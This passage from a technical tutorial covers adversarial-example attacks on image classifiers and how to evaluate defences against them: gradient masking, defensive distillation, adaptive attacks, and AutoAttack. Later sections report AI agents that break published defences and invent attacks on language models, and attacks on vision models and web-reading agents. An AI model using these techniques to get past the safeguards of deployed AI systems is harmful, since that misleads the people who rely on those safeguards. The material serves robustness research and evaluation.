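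All the figures from Szegedy's and Kurakin's groups count any wrong label as a success. Getting a second model to give the chosen label is much harder. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, found that targeted examples from existing methods almost never made another model give the target label. Examples made against several models at once succeeded much more often.

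Zhao, Liu and Larson (2021) found in *On Success and Simplicity* that earlier studies had mostly stopped their attacks too soon. Simple iterative attacks transferred their target labels much better with more steps, especially when they raised the target's logit directly. This is consistent with the finding by Ozbulak's group that the gradient of cross-entropy shrinks once the source model is confident, while a logit's gradient does not. Kurakin's least-likely-label attack used cross-entropy and ran for only 20 steps at this budget, so its low transfer rate is weak evidence of how well longer targeted attacks can transfer.

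### Printed and photographed images

Kurakin and colleagues also tested whether adversarial examples survive a camera. They printed clean and altered images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone under normal indoor lighting, and cropped the photographs automatically. They then counted how many of the successful adversarial images Inception v3 classified correctly again:

| Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
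|---|---|---|---|
| One untargeted step | 61.1% | 33.3% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative | 71.7% | 52.1% | 40.4% |
| Iterative least likely label | 82.1% | 86.3% | 72.2% |

Each figure comes from at most 102 images, so small differences mean little, but the attacks rank in the same order at every budget. High confidence before printing did not help the iterative attacks. When the group used only images that the network misclassified with at least 80% confidence, photographing the prints undid 60.0% of the basic iterative examples and 87.5% of the least-likely-label ones at ε = 16. The rate for one-step examples fell to 5.1%.

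The group's explanation is that iterative attacks rely on subtle patterns that printing and photography destroy. In separate tests, blur, added noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80% or 90% of the iterative examples, while changes in brightness and contrast had little effect. The size of the perturbation probably matters as well, since iterative attacks often change pixels by less than the limit allows.

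None of these attacks took the camera into account, so the results are a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve with photographs. The results also count any wrong label as a success, so they don't show how often the classifier still assigned the attacker's chosen label to the photograph.

### Choosing a method

The best attack depends on whether the tester needs a particular label, a small distance or a fast result. The query counts below are for one run on one image, with the settings from earlier sections.

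| Purpose | Suitable method | Queries | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show quickly that an ordinary model is vulnerable | One sign step | 2 | A failure is very weak evidence of robustness |
| Reach a chosen label within an L-infinity budget | Targeted PGD with restarts | 40 for 20 steps | Check for the target label after every step |
| Measure robust accuracy at a standard L-infinity budget | AutoAttack | About 200 to 6,700 | Gives one point on the robustness curve |
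| Estimate the L2 distance to any wrong label quickly | SuperDeepFool | Tens of gradients | Plain DeepFool can greatly overestimate the distance |
| Find a small L2 change that gives a chosen label | DDN, or Carlini-Wagner if time allows | 200 for 100 steps of DDN; up to 180,000 for Carlini-Wagner | Report how the targets were chosen |
| Train a robust model | Many-step PGD, or a recent one-step method to save time | Depends on the number of steps | Test against a many-step attack throughout training |
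| Test transfer to another model | Iterative attack with momentum; for a chosen label, a long run with a logit loss | Depends on the number of steps | Count target labels separately from other errors |
| Reproduce results from 2013 | L-BFGS | Up to several thousand | Results depend on the search over c |

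## Checking whether a failed attack means a robust model

An attack can fail because no adversarial example exists within its budget, or because the search missed one. Testers confused the two when evaluating defensive distillation, a defence by Papernot and colleagues that cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then attacked distilled networks with their own method and found an adversarial example for every image they tried.

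### How distillation stopped the attacks

Distillation trains one network to copy another's output probabilities. The defensive version uses two networks of the same size and a temperature T, a number that divides every logit before softmax:

1. Train the first network on the correct labels, with T set to a high value such as 100.
2. Run it on the training images at the same T and record its probabilities.
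3. Train the second network on those probabilities, again at the same T.
4. Use the second network with T = 1.

During training, the second network learns to produce logits about 100 times larger than usual, to make up for the division. In step 4 the division stops but the logits stay large. Carlini and Wagner added up the absolute values of the logits for each image and got an average of 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on a distilled one.

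Multiplying every logit in the three-class example by 100 has a similar effect. It changes no label and no distance. The L2 distance to C, for instance, is now 390/1,300, which is still 0.3. But it wipes out the slope of C's probability at (0.4, 0.5):

| For target C | Original logits | Logits × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| C's logit | −3.9 | −390 |
| C's probability | 0.015 | 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁷⁰ |
| Length of the probability's gradient | 0.19 | 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁶⁷ |
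| Length of the margin loss's gradient | 13 | 1,300 |

The smallest positive number a 32-bit format can store is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds both the probability and its gradient to zero.

In exact arithmetic, cross-entropy should not have this problem. Its gradient is the probability's gradient divided by the probability, and 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁶⁷ divided by 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁷⁰ is about 1,300, the same as for the margin loss. But if a program computes the probability first, both numbers round to zero and it has to divide zero by zero. A program that computes the loss directly from the logits avoids this division, so the same attack can work in one library and fail in another.

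L-BFGS and DeepFool failed on distilled networks because they ran on the softmax probabilities. L-BFGS worked again with the margin loss, and Carlini and Wagner say that dividing the logits by T before softmax would also fix it. One version of the saliency-map attack failed for a different reason. It used logits but gave them all equal weight, so it would not change a pixel that helped the target if the change helped an irrelevant label more. The fast gradient sign method still failed when the logits were divided by T, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

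These are their attack's average distances for random targets, with 100% success throughout:

| Norm | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L-infinity | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no value. That seems a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where the L2 and L-infinity distances rose by about 80%. Either the defence helped somewhat or distilled networks were harder for the attack to search. Still, an L2 change of 0.60, if spread evenly, shifts each colour value by less than three steps, so the altered images would look much the same as the originals.

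The temperature experiment is more damaging to the defence. With the saliency-map attack, success on MNIST fell from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100, which looked like a steady gain in robustness. With Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, temperature had almost no correlation (−0.05) with the distance between the original images and their adversarial examples.

Carlini and Wagner also broke defensive distillation without using the distilled network's gradients. They made adversarial examples on an ordinary MNIST network, raised the confidence parameter κ, and tested the examples on a distilled network. Nearly all of them transferred once κ reached 40, compared with about 20 for a second ordinary network. A tester can run the same check on any defence that blocks gradients.

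### Gradient masking

Distillation is a case of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients mislead or stall an attack although adversarial examples exist nearby. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied nine defences accepted at one machine-learning conference and circumvented seven of them. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three ways in which a defence can mask its gradients:

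- **Shattered gradients:** part of the defence has no derivative, or causes numerical errors that make the gradient wrong.
- **Stochastic gradients:** the defence changes the network or the input at random, so the gradient differs from one run to the next.
- **Exploding or vanishing gradients:** the defence feeds its output back through a network many times, which acts like an extremely deep network.

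A tester can often detect masking without knowing the true distance to an adversarial example, because some results are impossible if the attack works properly:

- An attack with no limit on the size of the change should always succeed, since it can choose any valid image, including one that the model gives another label.
- Many small steps should do at least as much damage as one large step within the same budget.
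- Following the gradient should do more damage than adding random noise.
- The loss that the attack minimises should fall, and then level off.

The first check fails in the three-class example with logits multiplied by 100. An attack targeting C that uses the rounded probabilities never moves, even with a budget of 1. Yet the image (0, 0.5) has label C and is well within that budget.

A large budget also limits the robust accuracy any model can have. With an L-infinity budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every MNIST digit into the same grey square. The model gives that square one label, so its robust accuracy can't exceed the share of the most common digit, about 11%. A test that reports 95% at this budget must be wrong.

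### Finding the fault

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned checks like these into six automatic tests, each with a suggested repair:

| Fault | What the test looks for | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero, or computing it gives an error | Use logits, or approximate the part that has no derivative |
| Noisy loss | The loss changes by at least 10% on average over 100 random points within an L2 distance of 0.001 | Average over many random draws |
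| Discarded success | The last image fails, but an earlier one succeeded | Return the best image |
| Unfinished search | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Use more steps or a larger step size |
| Attack on the wrong model | The image fools a simplified copy but not the defended model | Include every part of the defence |
| Stuck search | An attack with no size limit fails | Change the loss |

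If a single-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one, the iterative attack is likely failing to keep an adversarial example it found along the way, or using too small a step size. If random noise succeeds more often than a gradient-based attack, the cause may be a noisy loss or a missing derivative. If the loss doesn't fall at all, a gradient rounded to zero is a good first guess.

An ordinary smooth model should pass the noise test easily. In the three-class example, the cross-entropy for B is 1.328 and its gradient has length 3.7, so a move of 0.001 changes the loss by at most 0.3%.

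Backward pass differentiable approximation works around a missing derivative. The forward pass uses the real defence, and the backward pass computes the gradient as if the non-differentiable step left its input unchanged. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to the nearest 0.1 before classifying the image. Rounding is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is zero there. If the attack ignores the rounding on the backward pass, it gets the usual gradient for B, (−2.38, −2.87). A sign step of 0.16 gives (0.56, 0.66), which rounds to (0.6, 0.7). B's logit is then 0.4, so the attack succeeds.

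Against a defence that uses randomness, the attacker averages the loss over many random draws, a method called expectation over transformation. The noise in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so 100 draws reduce it tenfold. This can take a lot of computation. To attack a k-winners-take-all network, whose loss is very noisy, Pintor and colleagues averaged over 2,000 noisy copies of the image.

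They then corrected the flawed tests that earlier work had run on seven defences. The table gives robust accuracy on 100 images, at a budget of 0.5 for the distilled MNIST network and 8/255 for the CIFAR models. It also gives results for Auto-PGD with each of its two usual losses.

| Defence | Original test | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | Repaired test | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
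| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% | Gradient rounds to zero |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% | Noisy loss |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% | Noisy loss |
| Ensemble of diverse networks | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% | Only 10 steps |
| Detector of adversarial examples | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% | Steps too small |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% | Attack ignored the compression |
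| Classifier with a rejection class | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% | Steps too small; search trapped in the rejection class |

Neither version of Auto-PGD is reliable alone. With the cross-entropy loss, distillation looked almost perfectly robust, while with the DLR loss, the attack missed most of the adversarial examples for the detector. Taking the better of the two results is enough for four of the defences, but leaves a large error on the noisy networks and on JPEG compression. As a control, Pintor's group tested an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, and neither triggered an alarm.

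Some faults were in the software. The PGD attacks in four popular libraries returned the last image even if an earlier one had succeeded. AutoAttack returned the original image when it found no adversarial example. This can spoil a transfer test, because the attacked images then include unaltered ones.

Even if no test raises an alarm, the model may not be robust. Pintor and colleagues compare their tests to software testing, which can find known kinds of bugs but can't show that a program has none.

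An alarm also may not mean that an evaluation is unreliable. Auto-PGD attacks with no size limit failed on at least two of ten images for each of six recent robust models, five of them from RobustBench. The paper reporting these results calls all six evaluations unreliable. That may be too strong for the five RobustBench models, since an attack can get stuck far from the original image and still search the small region within 8/255 of it well.

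### Attacks that know the defence

An adaptive attack is one designed for a particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen published defences, even though the defences' developers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

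The same problem keeps appearing in new settings. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested defences for AI agents that read web pages as images. Against an attacker who did not know the defence, accuracy was 40.0% with JPEG compression and 39.6% with added noise. An attacker who knew it reduced these to 8.3% and 12.1%. The test used only 60 pages, but the drops are much larger than the statistical uncertainty.

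*Dashed Line Defense* (2026) attacks AAA-sine, an earlier defence that alters a model's output scores to mislead attackers who search by submitting images and reading the scores. The attack first tries to lower the loss, switches to raising it when progress stops, and keeps alternating. This simple change reduced accuracy from 61.7% to 41.5%.

Knowing the defence isn't enough if the attack weighs its goals badly. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) defends CLIP, a model that matches images with text, by adding a detector. The adaptive attack has to cause an error and also keep the detector quiet, so it adds a penalty for detection with weight β:

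| β | Accuracy with the defence | Accuracy without the defence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.6% | 0.0% |
| 0.1 | 27.2% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 34.7% | 2.6% |

At β = 1 the attack puts too much weight on avoiding detection. This weakens it even against the undefended model, and makes the defence look 7.5 points stronger than it does at β = 0.1. β works much like the trade-off constant c in the Carlini-Wagner attack and needs its own search. A finer search might lower the 27.2% further.

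### AutoAttack and RobustBench

AutoAttack became the standard test largely because it leaves the tester so little to get wrong. Its step sizes need no tuning, and it combines four attacks that tend to fail in different ways:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy
- Auto-PGD with targeted DLR
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change instead of filling a budget
- Square Attack, a black-box search that uses only the model's outputs

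AutoAttack runs its four attacks one after another and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Square Attack is a check on the others because it doesn't use gradients, so masked gradients don't affect it. RobustBench flags a model's result as possibly flawed if accuracy is lower under Square Attack than under the gradient attacks. This check can miss problems because searching without gradients is much harder. AutoAttack also displays a warning when it detects randomness or zero gradients.

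By 2026, the best CIFAR-10 model scored 75.28% at 8/255, compared with 44.04% for Mądry's 2017 network. The public table has made this progress easy to follow because it lists every model's score against the same attacks.

The fixed design also has drawbacks. Scionis and colleagues point out that AutoAttack gives testers no way to tell whether high accuracy comes from a strong defence or a weak attack. It also has no faster configuration for a quick test and no stronger one for testers with more computing power. Adaptive AutoAttack, a variant that tries different losses and settings, does somewhat better but takes much more computation.

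### How close attacks come to the true minimum

An exact solver can check whether a small network is robust where an attack has failed, because it searches until it has ruled out every closer adversarial example. In the 2017 comparison with Reluplex, the Carlini-Wagner attack's average L-infinity distance was about 10% longer than the true minimum, and some individual errors were much larger. A tester who relies on the attack will wrongly call an image robust if the allowed perturbation lies between the true minimum and the distance the attack found.

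The models on RobustBench are far too large for this kind of check, so testers can only compare attacks with one another. An ensemble of attacks can match the closest known adversarial example for every image and still be far from the true minimum distance if every attack tested misses the same closer examples.

### AI agents that break defences

Attacking a new defence takes expert time, so researchers have tested whether AI agents can do it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) collects 51 implementations of published defences, plus 24 cleaner versions that Google wrote for a self-study course. Finding code that still ran was hard, and the group could reproduce only 46 of 211 suitable papers with public code.

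The agent receives the defence's code, 1,000 images and an L-infinity budget, and has to produce altered images. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy falls below half of its accuracy on clean images, so a broken defence may still get many attacked images right. The agent works through four steps, which match what a human expert would do. This is how many of the 51 published defences reached each step with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best single model in the first version of the study:

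| Step | Defences |
|---|---|
| Run the defended model correctly | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Run a useful one-step attack | 13 |
| Break it with a many-step attack | 11 |

The agent failed most often at the first step, before it had computed any gradients, because many defences contained complicated code that it could not convert into a usable form. None of the models tested broke any of the 16 defences written in TensorFlow 1, an old library, because they kept calling functions that the library doesn't have. Without those 16 defences, the success rate would be 31% (11 out of 35) instead of 22%.

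Other failures came from gradient masking. In one case, the agent worked around a missing derivative by inventing a gradient that was just the sum of the pixels, which gave the attack no useful direction. When a defence had gradients but they were misleading, the agent never found the right fix.

Results improved within months. In the version that Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) presented that July, Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the published defences. An ensemble of agents broke 37% of them and 87% of the course versions, a gap that suggests messy code was still a large part of the difficulty. Agents have since become much better at programming, so these figures probably understate what they can do now.

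Agents can also invent attacks. *Claudini* (2026) reports that coding agents working without human help devised white-box attacks on language models that beat more than 30 existing methods, though they did much worse without a library of earlier attacks to build on. These results weaken Tramèr and colleagues' conclusion that adaptive attacks can't be automated. A fixed script still can't anticipate every defence, but an agent can read a defence's code and revise its attack.

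### Do small changes matter?

Real attackers rarely have to keep every pixel within 8/255 of its original value. Someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter can crop it, rotate it or cover part of it. In the 2013 attack on PDF detectors, the attacker could add keywords but not remove them, and a norm can't express that rule. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge in *AutoAdvExBench* that small-norm attacks are very different from common security exploits. On this view, years of work on small-norm robustness have measured resistance to a threat that hardly anyone faces.

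Letting an attacker make larger changes as well as small ones can't raise a model's robust accuracy, because the attacker can still use the small ones. A model with 10% robust accuracy at 8/255 therefore has at most 10% against an attacker with a wider choice. This doesn't hold for attackers whose limits are different rather than looser. For example, someone who holds a printed picture up to a camera can make large changes but can't control each pixel exactly.

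A high score is much weaker evidence of robustness than a low score is of vulnerability. It measures robustness in only one norm at one perturbation budget, and models that rank first in L-infinity can rank near the bottom in L1 or L2. It doesn't measure robustness to rotation, stickers or changes in lighting.

Small changes also matter more now that models have started to act on images from strangers. A seller who controls a picture on a shopping page can set its exact pixels, and may want it to look normal to human customers. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, ran untargeted PGD on two open models that answer questions about images, LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision. Both lost accuracy. Llama 3.2 Vision started with lower accuracy but lost less, especially at larger perturbation budgets.

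Researchers also use these attacks to study how a network's design affects its sensitivity. In *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025) examined differential attention, which computes two attention maps (the weights a transformer gives to parts of its input) and subtracts 0.8 times the second from the first to remove noise. If the two maps have gradients of equal size, the result is 0.2 times as sensitive as one map when the gradients point the same way, but 1.8 times as sensitive when they point in opposite directions. Takahashi's group argues that training encourages the gradients to point in opposite directions. Under PGD, differential attention was generally at least as easy to fool as standard attention.

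I think the objection is right about what a good score proves, but it does not make a bad score harmless.

### What a report of an attack should state

A reader can judge a robustness figure only if the report includes enough to repeat the attack and to rule out the faults above:

- **The task:** the norm, the budget, the pixel scale, and whether the altered images survived rounding to whole colour values.
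- **What counts as success:** any wrong label or one chosen label, and how the tester chose the targets.
- **The images:** how many, and whether they include images that the model already got wrong. At an accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 10 points for 100 images and 3 points for 1,000.
- **The attack:** the library and version, loss, number of steps, step size, restarts, and any search over c or a similar weight.
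- **The cost:** forward and backward passes per image, including failed runs and any averaging over random draws.
- **The defence:** which parts the attack took into account, and how it handled parts that were random or had no derivative.
- **The checks:** results with no size limit, with one step, with random noise, and with examples transferred from an undefended model.
- **The result:** accuracy over a range of budgets, and for minimum-distance attacks, the success rate beside the average or median distance, since an average over successes alone can make a failing attack look precise.
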